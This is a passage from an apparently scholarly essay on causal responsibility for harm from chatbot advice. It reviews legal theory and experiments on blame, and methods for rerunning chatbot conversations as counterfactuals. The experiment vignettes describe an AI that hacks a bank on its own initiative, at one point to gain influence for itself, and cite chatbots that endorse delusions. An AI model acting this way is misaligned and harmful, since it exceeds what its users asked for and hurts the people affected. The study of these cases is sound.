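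But the view doesn't show that reasons have no effects. Williams said that his doctrine was not a scientific theory, and that people can study human behaviour as the product of causes. If a man stops taking his medicine because he read that he could, and would otherwise have continued, his stopping depended on what he read, just as the fire depended on the cigarette. His judgment was part of how the effect happened. It would be strange for a company to advertise that its chatbot helps people change their habits and then deny that its replies can affect what they do.

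According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought an act can belong to more than one person. When one person triggers another's voluntary act, he thought we should ask how strong a stimulus it took. If a slight, commonplace stimulus was enough, the second person's character explains most of the act, but if it took a stimulus that would have overcome almost anyone, the act belongs to the first person too. Feinberg also thought that the more expectable a reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, even if it is fully voluntary.

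The *Wallace* case shows the difference between the two approaches. A woman attacked her former lover with acid, leaving him in constant pain and dependent on nursing care. Many months later, after doctors had ruled out any improvement, he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal. Belgian doctors had confirmed that he was of sound mind and that he had considered the decision carefully, so his choice seems as free, deliberate and informed as such a choice can be. The Court of Appeal nevertheless let a jury consider whether the attacker had caused his death. The jury did not convict her of murder. *Involuntary Voluntary Action* (2023) argues that the courts applied the test from *Kennedy* inconsistently. On Feinberg's approach, the attack clearly remains a cause of his death, because he had clung to life until his situation became hopeless, and she had created that situation.

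Feinberg's approach has an unwelcome consequence for chatbots. A fragile person needs little prompting to act, so the more vulnerable the user, the more his act would seem to be his own. *Novus Actus and Beyond* adds two qualifications. An unusual reaction counts as expectable if the person who prompted it had special information about the person who reacted, and someone who knowingly exploits a weakness can't use the fact that little prompting was needed as a defense. A company that stores months of a user's messages may well have such information, but it may not know what the messages contain in the sense that matters for blame.

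The view that influence is ordinary causation seems right about what happened, while the view that persuasion leaves the choice intact is right about the user. The two views conflict only if responsibility is a fixed quantity, and people don't treat it as one. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* reports that people assign more total blame when more actors are involved. In Murray and Lombrozo's last experiment, a person who brought about a killing without bypassing the killer's reasoning scored 5.90, slightly higher than the killer himself, who scored 5.42.

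### A misinformed user and a determined one

The man in the running example stopped his medicine deliberately and under no pressure, but he believed stopping was safe because the chatbot had told him so. His choice was therefore uninformed about the most important fact, and under Hart and Honoré's principle it does not displace the chatbot's wrong reply as a cause of the harm. Feinberg's approach gives the same result, since a patient who asks whether he may stop a medicine and is told yes can be expected to stop. The pharmacist's lapse doesn't displace the reply either, because failing to notice something is not a deliberate act.

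The case is less clear if he had read the leaflet in the packet, which warned him not to stop without seeing a doctor, but believed the chatbot instead. He had the correct information, but how informed his choice was depends on why he trusted the chatbot more. If the chatbot had confidently dismissed the leaflet's warning, that would be part of the reason.

Suppose a second man knows exactly what could happen if he stops taking his medication. The side effects are ruining his life, and after discussing them with his doctor, he has decided to accept the risk. He asks the chatbot how other patients have reduced the dose, follows its accurate answer and comes to harm. His choice is free, deliberate and informed, so under Hart and Honoré's principle the harm is his own doing. If he could easily have found the same answer in a library, the chatbot's reply is not a but-for cause, although it is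 still a cause under the modified HP definition because it was the answer he used. His intention to stop would have persisted through many changes of circumstance, including the loss of the chatbot as a source.

The same reasoning applies to a user who has decided to injure someone else and asks for help, but it doesn't excuse the helper. Williams accepted that a helper can be responsible as an accomplice, even though he thought only the person who commits the crime causes the harm.

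It can be hard to tell whether a user had made up his mind. People often announce a decision to find out how others will react, and someone who sounds certain during a crisis may feel differently the next day. If a discouraging reply would have led him to drop the plan, he was still deciding when he asked, and an encouraging one may have persuaded him. The decision may also have come out of earlier conversations with the same chatbot. If the second man had accepted the risk only because of something false the chatbot told him a month before, his later request would show how firmly he had decided, but the decision would still be based on the false statement.

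## What experiments show when one of the agents is an AI

When Adam told Ben to attack Veronica and Ben did, people rated Ben as more of a cause of her death than Adam. Carro and Lagnado used a story about a different crime, in which an AI followed a person's instruction. This time, participants rated the person who gave the instruction as more of a cause than the AI.

### A bank hack with an AI in the chain

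In the basic story, an AI system that millions of people use breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Investigators find that a user, Henry Brown, had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" without mentioning banks or crime. The AI considered various options and chose the hack by itself.

Participants rated Henry and the AI separately on four scales from 0 to 100: how far each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, how well each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without that agent. The last is a counterfactual rating and runs the opposite way from the others, so a low score means participants thought the losses depended on the agent, much as the but-for test requires. Because the ratings are separate, Henry's and the AI's scores don't have to add up to 100.

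The 50 people in the first experiment rated the AI 80.4 for causality and Henry 42.2. They also rated the AI higher for blame (78.4 against 45.0) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1). They thought the losses were less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Henry (38.3), so they saw the AI as more necessary. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

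A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied the AI's agency, or how much it decides. At low agency, Henry is a malicious user who tells the AI to get money by infiltrating accounts at the bank, so he sets both the goal and the means. Medium agency is the basic story, in which he sets the goal and the AI finds the means. At high agency, he tells the AI only that he has promising political projects and wants to fund a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and hacks the accounts for that reason.

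At low agency, participants rated Henry 82.0 for causality and the AI 62.2. The order reversed at medium agency, where the AI chose the means, with Henry at 50.9 and the AI at 79.5. The ratings hardly changed at high agency (48.0 and 78.1), where the AI also chose its own goal.

The counterfactual ratings don't explain the low-agency result. Participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without Henry (24.0) and without the AI (21.8), but they rated Henry as 20 points more causal. The gap in blame was about twice as large (86.7 for Henry, 47.4 for the AI). People who read about an obedient AI were fairly willing to say that it caused the losses but much less willing to blame it.

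The foreseeability ratings are odder, because the AI carries out the same hack at every level of agency and nothing in the story gives it better information at medium agency than at low. Participants still gave it 68.9 for foreseeability when it had chosen the hack (medium agency) and 51.9 when Henry had ordered it (low agency). Either they took choosing a plan as a sign of understanding it, or their view of who was guilty affected their view of who knew what.

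### When the AI gives the instruction

The AI's high rating in the basic story could mean that people judge machines harshly. To test this, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles and gave 160 new participants a story in which the AI gives the instructions and Henry acts on them. In one version, a rogue AI tells Henry to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank, and he does so. In the other, it tells him only to make money quickly, and he decides on his own to hack the accounts.

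Henry was now the greater cause in both versions. He scored 84.4 to the AI's 56.3 when he followed its specific instruction, and 92.7 to its 27.4 when the hack was his own idea. The same act also scored higher when the human did it. Henry scored 92.7 for choosing to hack the bank, compared with the 79.5 the AI had scored when it made that choice. The AI scored 56.3 for ordering the hack, compared with the 82.0 Henry had scored when he gave the order.

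The version in which the AI names the crime and Henry commits it is the closest to a chatbot talking a user into something. Participants rated the AI well below Henry as a cause, but above the middle of the scale. Adam, the human instigator in the study by Cheung and colleagues, scored 75.0. The two stories differ too much for a close comparison, but the AI scored lower than Adam, as the role swap would lead us to expect for a machine adviser.

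In the swapped story, the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign, which keeps the motive the same. Participants may have found this hard to take seriously and might have rated a more believable AI differently. Henry also knew that he was committing a crime. None of the versions includes a person who does not know he is doing anything dangerous, such as someone who stops a medicine because a chatbot wrongly said he could.

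### Adding a developer and taking the AI apart

Two further experiments, each with about 160 people, added more agents. In one, participants also learned about the AI's developer. At low agency, the developer's security tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors to market. At medium agency, the developer had not tested the system enough, and experts said the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. Henry went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it.

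In the other experiment, the AI in the story was split into a language model, which turned Henry's request into a plan, and an agentic tool, which had access to the necessary resources and carried out the transfers. The table compares the average causality ratings with those from the story with only Henry and an undivided AI.

| Version of the story | Henry | AI | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
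| Low agency, Henry and the AI only | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| Low agency, developer ignored its tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Low agency, AI in two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (model), 56.7 (tool) | – |
| Medium agency, Henry and the AI only | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Medium agency, developer tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Medium agency, AI in two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (model), 78.4 (tool) | – |

Participants rated the developer about as causal as Henry at low agency and about as causal as the AI at medium agency. The developer's causality rating was similar whether it had ignored a known danger (77.9) or failed to look for one (81.8), and the blame ratings were just as close. Participants did notice the difference in knowledge, rating foreseeability for the developer at 80.8 in the first case and 61.7 in the second. So a company that releases a medical chatbot without testing it may seem no less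 a cause of harm than one that knew of the danger. This result doesn't fit well with Reuter and colleagues' suggestion that people hesitate to call someone the cause of a bad outcome that the person did not foresee.

At medium agency, adding the developer lowered Henry's rating from 50.9 to 38.1, even though this version also described Henry leaving the AI unattended. Causal superseding predicts this drop, because the developer broke a norm and Henry's request was innocent. At low agency, where Henry intended the crime, the developer's misconduct did not reduce Henry's rating.

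Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for this is weak. The AI's rating also fell, by 6 points compared with Henry's 13, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The comparison also uses two experiments with different participants, whose average age was 38 in one and 46 in the other.

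Dividing the AI halved Henry's rating, from 50.9 to 25.0, although it added no human. This makes the conclusion even harder to accept. His ratings for blame and foreseeability also fell. Carro and Lagnado compare this with cases of overdetermination, in which people hold each of several sufficient causes less responsible. But the language model and the tool are not each sufficient, since a plan does nothing unless something carries it out. A simpler possibility is that each named part that does something wrong makes a vague request for money seem less serious by comparison. The same explanation would apply to the developer.

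They also report that the AI itself seemed less causal when it was divided into a language model and a tool, as its rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The tool was rated 78.4, almost the same as the undivided AI.

How someone describes a system may therefore change how people see its user. "He asked the AI for money, and it hacked a bank" and "he asked for money, the language model planned a hack, and the tool carried it out" can describe the same event. A family suing over a chatbot's advice has reason to describe the model, the memory feature and the missing filter separately, while the company might prefer to say "ChatGPT". It is unknown whether the effect extends to a user who acts on the advice himself, because Henry does nothing after making his request.

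### Distance, norms, intention and autonomy

Closeness to the harm can't fully explain these ratings. At low agency the AI makes the transfers, but participants rated Henry higher. They also rated the developer, who had finished work before Henry typed anything, at 78 or more in both versions. Closeness may still affect how people rate one machine relative to another. At medium agency, participants rated the tool, which acted last, about 10 points higher than the language model, though at low agency the difference was too small to be reliable.

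People's causality ratings also do not simply reflect how much the outcome depended on each agent. When the low-agency story included the developer, participants rated the chance that the losses would have happened without Henry at 58.8, compared with 24.0 when the story did not mention a developer. Perhaps they thought that once such a system was on the market, someone else would have used it in the same way. They still gave Henry the highest causality rating in the story, so people can see someone as a major cause even when they think the harm would probably have happened without him. This fits the modified HP definition's treatment of preemption better than it fits the but-for test.

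Intention, norms and autonomy are much harder to tell apart. At medium agency, only the AI decides to hack the bank, breaks the law and freely chooses the means, and it is also closest to the harm, so every explanation predicts a high rating for it. The developer's rating shows that intention is not required, because nobody in the story accuses the developer of wanting the bank to lose money. A broken norm seems to have been enough in that case. But a broken norm can't explain why Henry is rated higher than the AI at low agency, when his order and the AI's hack are both illegal.

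Carro and Lagnado favour autonomy as the explanation. Ben could have refused to attack Veronica, whereas an AI that follows instructions looks like a mechanism that passes Henry's influence on to the bank. They connect this with Alicke's culpable control model, in which blame depends on a person's control over the outcome. Autonomy would also explain the role swap, since a human who takes orders from an AI can ignore them.

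They did not ask participants how autonomous they thought the AI was, and other explanations fit the same ratings. Participants may have thought that an obedient AI intends nothing, in which case intention would explain the ratings. Or they may be reluctant to give a machine the same standing as a person, however free it is. If more autonomy always meant more causation, participants would have rated the AI that chose its own goal as more of a cause than the one that chose only the means, but they didn't. A story in which the AI freely picks a lawful method that goes wrong by accident would separate autonomy from norm-breaking and intention. It would also be closer to most chatbot cases, in which nobody thinks the system was trying to hurt anyone.

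The wording of the story also explains part of the result. At medium agency, participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which already describes it as an agent. In a dispute over a real conversation, the company would probably describe the same output as text that the model predicted from the user's words.

### A chatbot in place of a counsellor

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) used a setting much closer to the chatbot lawsuits. A clinician called Carol recommends a mental-health service to a patient, who uses it and harms herself a few hours later. For half of the 298 participants, the service is a virtual assistant called BeBetter, and Alex is the founder and chief AI officer of the company that develops it. For the other half, it is a telephone helpline, where a man called Ben takes the call and Alex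 is the founder and lead trainer.

They also varied how much empathy the patient received. In the high-empathy version, BeBetter or Ben calms the patient and guides her through breathing exercises. In the medium version, the answers follow a script and do not respond to what she says, and in the low version, they are uncaring. Each participant read one of the six combinations and rated the three agents on the four scales that Carro and Lagnado used.

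Participants rated the chatbot, BeBetter, and the human, Ben, about equally for both causality and blame at every level of empathy, although Qiao and colleagues had expected them to judge the chatbot more harshly. Only about 50 people read each version, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but a large one probably would have shown.

The difference appeared in how participants rated everyone else. When Ben followed the script or was uncaring, they saw him as more of a cause than Alex, who had trained him. When he was uncaring, they also blamed him more. But their ratings of BeBetter and Alex, who had designed it, never differed reliably for either causality or blame. Across all three agents, both ratings were higher when the service was an AI. People seem to attribute harm more readily to a chatbot's developer than to the trainer of a human who has finished his training.

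Participants thought Ben had more foresight than BeBetter in the medium and low versions, and that the chatbot's developer had more foresight than the chatbot. They therefore judged BeBetter to be just as causal and blameworthy as a person they credited with more foresight. This runs against Lagnado and Channon's general finding that people give higher ratings of cause and blame when an outcome is foreseeable. Several participants, however, refused to blame BeBetter at all, because they said a computer program has no feelings and can't be guilty.

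Empathy had a larger effect than whether the agent was human or machine. Participants saw all three agents as most causal when the patient met with indifference and least causal when she met with kindness. In the high-empathy version, they also thought it most likely that she would have harmed herself anyway. Qiao and colleagues suggest that participants inferred she must have been determined to hurt herself if she did so even after a caring conversation. Participants' written explanations fit this interpretation. The patient's own action came up in 23.9% of them after a caring conversation, 10.3% after a scripted one and 4% after an uncaring one.

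This inference could mislead people in real cases. A chatbot can be affectionate and still be wrong or too ready to agree, so a warm manner is weak evidence that a reply was safe. If observers conclude from a sympathetic transcript that the user would have come to harm regardless, they will be relying on tone, which can't establish that. In the experiment, high empathy came with useful help, so the results can't show how people judge warmth without useful help.

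The most serious gap is that participants did not rate the patient. Qiao and colleagues understandably left her out because the subject is sensitive, but as a result the experiment closest to the lawsuits has no rating for the user. Participants mentioned her without being asked, and some thought she was the most direct cause. If they had rated her, their ratings for BeBetter, Alex and Carol might have been different, just as the ratings for Henry changed when another agent was added to the story.

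### Whether people judge machines more harshly

Researchers have reached conflicting answers to this question, partly because they have made two different comparisons. They have compared people's causal ratings of an AI with their ratings of the human in the same story, and with their ratings of a human who does the same thing as the AI in a different version. In the basic bank story, people rate the AI as far more causal than Henry, but they rate a human who makes the AI's choice as more causal still. Whether people seem to judge machines more harshly than humans therefore depends on which comparison is cited.

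Results differ even among experiments that hold the behaviour constant. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people six short stories in which a mistake by either a human driver or an automated car leads to a crash. A second experiment with 317 people used five stories and added unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. In both experiments, participants gave the automated cars more blame and higher causality ratings than human drivers for the same mistakes, although the differences were small.

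This may be because people demand more of automated cars than of drivers, even while thinking the cars less competent. Franklin and colleagues' participants said they had expected a mistake slightly more from the machines. The result therefore doesn't seem to come from higher expectations of competence, which lead people to blame an expert more than a beginner for the same error. Participants who trusted automated cars more did blame them more, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

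In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared a human, a corporation and an AI. They reasoned that a corporation falls between a person, for whom people invented the notion of blame, and a machine, to which it may not apply. Later summaries of the result differ. Carro and Lagnado write that the robot received less blame than the human or the corporation for the same decision, while Nguyen and others describe the blame as relatively similar for all three.

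Much may depend on whether the harm is an accident. Qiao and colleagues cite research in which people judged humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by results, especially after accidents and physical injuries. This would explain why people judge an automated car more harshly than a driver who makes the same mistake, but judge the human bank robber more harshly than the AI. A wrong answer about a medicine is more like a driving error than a robbery, so the AI's ratings in the bank story may be lower than those a chatbot would get for such an answer. Qiao and colleagues also mention an exception to the pattern, a study of air crashes in which people blamed the humans more.

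Whether a study finds a bias against AI can also depend on which question participants answer. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) reports that participants rated the same choice as less moral when an AI made it (53.1, compared with 61.7 for a human). When asked whether the choice was wrong, or whether it was permissible, they did not distinguish between the AI and the human.

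### AI systems that only give advice

Unlike the AI in the bank story, a chatbot usually advises rather than acts. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied an assistant that can only warn a driver, by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. Their 746 participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. When a crash occurred, they rated the assistant on average 47 points higher if it had been switched on than if it had been off, and the driver 28 points lower. The driver still scored 68 points more than the assistant. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel.

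A follow-up with 194 people removed the label "AI" but kept the device otherwise similar. Participants did not rate this ordinary device as more responsible when it was switched on. They had called both devices tools when asked, so calling a system a tool did not stop them from holding it responsible. There is weaker evidence that the label also reduces the driver's responsibility. His rating fell by 28 points with the AI and by 17 points with the ordinary device. Longin and colleagues did not find the 17-point drop significant, but it is not obviously different from the drop with the AI.

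When the driver avoided the crash, the AI assistant got about as much credit as the driver, and much more credit than it had got blame, by 86 points. The public may therefore give a company generous credit when its chatbot gives good advice. The experiment can't show what happens when the advice is bad, because the danger was real in every version and the assistant's job was to point it out.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compares human and AI advisers. When someone followed selfish advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (37.8) than to an AI (35.7). The same small gap appeared when someone followed advice to behave well, but not when they ignored it. A two-point gap is unlikely to matter in any single case, and it is much smaller than the 26-point gap between a human and an AI giving orders in the bank story.

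Carro and Lagnado report two findings from 2025 in little detail. Brailsford and colleagues found that people working with everyday AI systems tended to attribute more responsibility to the systems, and Mei and colleagues found that people blamed humans less than automated systems in driving. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports that the more of a mind people see in an AI, the more they blame it and the less they hold the human to account. An AI is also a convenient target because blame doesn't harm it and the accuser doesn't risk treating an innocent person unjustly.

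### Asking for shares of fault

Most of these experiments let participants rate every agent as highly as they like. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had 199 Americans divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Participants did this for each of two stories, after learning a simplified legal notion of fault. Under that notion, an act counts only if it was careless, the harm would not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

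About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story, but in three-quarters of the individual judgments they gave it none. In the bank story, by contrast, the AI's average blame rating was above 68 out of 100 whenever it chose the hack. The definition of fault probably explains some of the difference, since it is strange to ask whether software took reasonable care. Participants also had to divide a fixed total, so any points they gave the AI had to come from someone else, which probably explains some of it too.

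In one of the four stories, a man with obesity asks a fit friend for a way to lose weight quickly. The friend gets a diet plan from a chatbot, with a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The friend passes on both and suggests adding a weekly 24-hour fast. The man has a kidney condition that he has never mentioned. He ignores the warning and ends up in hospital because of the fasting, not the chatbot's diet, which was safe.

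Only 9.5% of the judgments about this story gave the AI any fault, and once participants could no longer choose the AI, they assigned the victim an average of 64.3% of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues designed the story so that the chatbot and its company contributed nothing to the injury and the victim never spoke to the chatbot, so these results should not be read as the public's view of chatbot medical advice. If the chatbot had instead told the man to fast and given him no warning, the story would resemble the cases now in court.

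After the first round, the researchers told participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, participants moved part of its share to the victim, the user or both. This is the study's most useful result, because the whole share should have passed to the company if people thought of an AI's fault as really its maker's.

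One participant assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. But people often scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, and the victim or user gained more than that in only 26 of the 95 cases where the comparison was possible.

This complicates the finding that people didn't distinguish BeBetter from Alex, who designed it. People can rate a chatbot and its developer about equally and still think of them as separate wrongdoers, and some participants plainly saw them as separate. One gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting a shop's records and none to the company behind it, which they thought had not been directly involved.

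People are again divided over who is responsible when the user is the target of the chatbot's replies. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people judge manipulative chatbot replies. In one scenario, where the chatbot's reasoning was hidden from the user, 13 participants held the language model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. By contrast, people overwhelmingly blame the company for older kinds of manipulative design, such as misleading buttons on a website. Some participants thought that a disclaimer blurred the company's responsibility and saw it as an attempt to deflect blame. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people may assign the user little responsibility when a reply is plainly manipulative. They might judge a user who acted on the reply differently.

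### From these stories to a man who stops his medicine

Together, the experiments support only a rough prediction for the running example. People would probably rate the company's causal responsibility highly because it released the chatbot untested, as they did for the developer who skipped the security tests. They would probably not treat the chatbot as a mere instrument, even if they called it a tool. The man's rating is the hardest to predict. He asked an innocent question, like Henry at medium agency, who scored about 51. But he is also the one who acted, like Henry in the role-swapped story, who scored over 80.

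None of the experiments has a chatbot give false advice to someone who believes it, follows it and is hurt. In the bank story the victims are a bank and its customers, who had no say in what happened, so participants had no reason to consider whether a victim should have known better. The patient in the counselling story is both user and victim, but she followed no advice, and participants did not rate her. An experiment on the running example would need to vary whether the man had seen a warning, and whether a chatbot or a human pharmacist gave him the answer.

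The five bank experiments also all use one plot, so they show how the parts of that story affect the ratings, but not whether similar parts would have the same effect in a story about medicine. All the participants spoke English as a first language and lived in Britain or the United States. David Lagnado, a psychologist at University College London, is an author of the bank, counselling and car-crash studies, which helps explain why their methods are similar and why they might share weaknesses.

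Participants were also told the facts of the case. The bank story opens by saying that investigations have confirmed the hack, then explains what Henry wanted, what the AI decided and which tests the developer skipped. Someone reading about a real death learns these facts from one side or the other, often through a few alarming messages out of thousands. Participants in the bank and counselling studies still had to guess how likely the harm would have been without the AI, as readers of a real case do, but because the stories were invented, no evidence could prove their guesses wrong.

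## Finding out what would have happened without the chatbot

In the running example, the equations specify that the man would have found the same advice elsewhere if the chatbot had answered differently. Nobody has such equations for a real user. The but-for test, the modified HP definition and Beckers's repaired NESS test all compare what happened with a situation that didn't occur, so anyone who applies them to a real case needs evidence about what would have followed a different conversation.

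Investigators need evidence of both what the system would have said and what the user would then have done. They can rerun the system but not the user's decisions, so they need a different method for each.

### Running the conversation again

The most direct method is to take the log up to the disputed reply, change one thing and have the model reply again. The change might be an extra safety instruction in the system prompt (the hidden text that a company puts before each conversation) or a different version of the model. Because replies vary by chance, one new reply proves little. Suppose that in 1,000 reruns without the extra instruction, the chatbot wrongly tells the man 500 times that he may stop his medicine, and that in 1,000 reruns with it, the chatbot does so 100 times. Since nothing else changed and chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference, the drop from 50% to 10% can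 be attributed to the instruction.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed real conversations in this way. Eighteen people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, such as delusional thinking, gave researchers their transcripts. Moore and colleagues chose 589 stretches of up to 20 messages, most of them because the chatbot had done something worrying, such as endorsing a delusion. They gave other models each stretch up to one of the user's messages, then had a separate model score the replies.

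Replies that the researchers classed as "delusional" made up 86.2% of those scored in the original logs and 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which wrote about 64% of the original replies, the share was 50.3%. About half of the improvement therefore appears without a newer model, so we can't conclude from the comparison that GPT-5.4 would have prevented most of the bad replies.

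Moore and colleagues expected a gap because they had picked conversations that went badly. If a model gives a bad reply half the time and someone collects only the bad ones, 100% of the collected replies are bad, but only about 50% will be bad when the same model is rerun. Conversations in lawsuits are selected in much the same way. It is fairer to compare a rerun of the old model with a rerun of the new one, which here means 50.3% against 15.6%. Moore and colleagues add that the original chatbot may also have had a different system prompt, memories of other chats or a slightly different version of the model.

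The result also depends on how much of the conversation the investigators include, so a rerun that starts from a screenshot of the last few messages may not show how the chatbot would respond to the full conversation. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, gave GPT-5.4-mini the last message from each of 180 conversations, with and without the messages before it. By his estimate, 44.7% of the answers differed enough to change what the user might do. When he replaced the earlier messages with a summary of up to 160 words, 30.8% still differed from the answer to the full conversation. He generated only one answer per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and he excluded self-harm and high-stakes medical questions. But Moore and colleagues also found an effect in conversations about self-harm, where adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage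 self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### Keeping the random draws fixed

Reruns show how often a system goes wrong, but a family will want to know what would have happened on one occasion. If the chatbot gives the bad reply half the time even with a safety instruction, perhaps the instruction would have made no difference on that occasion.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, propose changing something in the conversation and generating the reply again with the same random numbers as before. They use a procedure called Gumbel-max, in which the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each possible next token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token's chance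 of being picked this way equals its probability under the model.

Suppose the man asks whether he can stop taking his medicine, and the reply must begin with one of three words: "Yes", "No" or "Ask" (as in "Ask your doctor"). The table applies the same random draws to the model's probabilities for each word, first without a safety instruction and then with one.

| Word | Random draw | Probability without instruction | Total | Probability with instruction | Total |
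| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.1 | −1.30 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.3 | −1.00 |
| Ask | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.80 | 0.6 | −0.11 |

"Yes" has the highest total without the instruction and "Ask" has the highest with it, so the instruction would have changed the reply on this occasion. If the draw for "Yes" had been 2.5 instead of 1.0, "Yes" would have had the highest total in both cases, and the instruction would not have changed the reply.

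Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator so that they can repeat the draws later. If a company hasn't stored this state, investigators can infer from the text which draws could have produced it, using the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024). In the three-word example, once we know that the reply began with "Yes", this method gives an 80% chance that the instruction would have changed it.

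The 80% figure depends on an assumption about how the program turns probabilities into words. If the program made fresh, independent random draws whenever the prompt changed, the figure would be 90%. Both procedures produce "Yes" 50% of the time without the instruction and 10% of the time with it, so no number of reruns can show which is right. Reruns can show that the figure is at least 80%, because at most 10 of every 50 bad replies could still be "Yes" with the instruction.

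Even with the random draws fixed, a small edit can change the output a lot. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the heroine of a model's story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve and reused the draws, the story began the same way, but its sad ending became a happy one. Investigators who make only one edit to a log could easily mistake this sensitivity for an effect of the edit's meaning, so they should try several wordings.

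Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a different problem. A model playing a text game picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Keeping the same draws makes option 2 more likely again, although a player who hid from the bear would presumably avoid the lion too. Pona and colleagues therefore classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and work out the counterfactual for that meaning instead of the specific action. Variable A in the running example is similar, because it records whether the chatbot reassured the man and ignores the words it used. Their method also needs only a supply of the model's replies and no access to its internals, so it is more practical for outsiders than recovering the exact draws.

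### Where reruns fail

All of these methods need the right system and a full record. The user may have deleted messages, and companies and families may disagree over who gets to see the rest. Many chatbots also carry information from earlier chats into new ones, and neither Moore and colleagues nor Tannenbaum tested the effect of this memory.

The model may no longer exist, as OpenAI said of the version that Sam Nelson used before his overdose. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without saying so. Even the same model can give different answers to the same prompt when its randomness is set to zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and that the number of requests in the group can change how the computer does the arithmetic. The resulting rounding differences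 are tiny, but they may change which of two tokens the model picks.

A more basic problem is that the user would have answered a changed reply differently, so the rest of the log no longer applies. Moore and colleagues avoid this by testing one reply at a time and returning to the original log for the next. But the old chatbot's earlier replies stay in the prompt, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that a chatbot's own previous messages strongly influence what it writes next. A safer model tested at message 300 has the old chatbot's mistakes in its prompt, so a replay may understate how much the safer model would have helped if the user had talked to it from the start.

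Researchers can have another model play the user and see how the new conversation goes. *DIAL* (2025) checked simulated users against an experiment with real ones, in which retraining meant to reduce a chatbot's problems had increased them. The simulated results changed in the same direction as the real ones for all three models compared. This is encouraging for questions about thousands of users, but a simulation that gets the average right can still be wrong about what a particular user would have typed.

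### What the user would have done

Evidence about the user starts with timing. If the man took his medicine every day for six years and stopped on the evening the chatbot said he could, the timing strongly suggests that the reply mattered. Timing is much weaker evidence when the user talks to a chatbot often. In a survey of 1,805 American adults under 50, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that 35.2% used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Many of their crises would come within days of a session even if the sessions had no effect.

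The user may also have written what he intended. A message like "I'll stop tonight unless you tell me not to" is good evidence that a different answer would have changed what he did. Statements about suicide are harder to interpret. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes a meta-analysis in which people with mood disorders who reported suicidal thoughts were not significantly more likely to die by suicide than those who did not (odds ratio 1.49, 95% CI 0.92 to 2.42). Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, add that 50 to 60% of those affected don't tell anyone, and that suicidal thoughts vary considerably in intensity. A user may therefore still be open to help after telling a chatbot he wants to die, or may have been in danger for months without telling anyone.

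A company will point to anything that put the user at risk before the conversation. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* observes that users in the current lawsuits showed warning signs before they used a chatbot. Such signs make it more likely that the person would have come to harm anyway, but they don't prove it. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs can explain why he became manic, but not whether he would have trusted his doctors more if the chatbot had agreed with them.

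Finally, investigators can check whether the same information was available elsewhere. They can repeat the search the user might have made and look at his browser history to see whether he usually compared sources. This evidence would bear on the variable I in the running example. Showing that false advice was easy to find is not enough, because the man would also have had to look for it and believe it.

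### The argument from unpredictability

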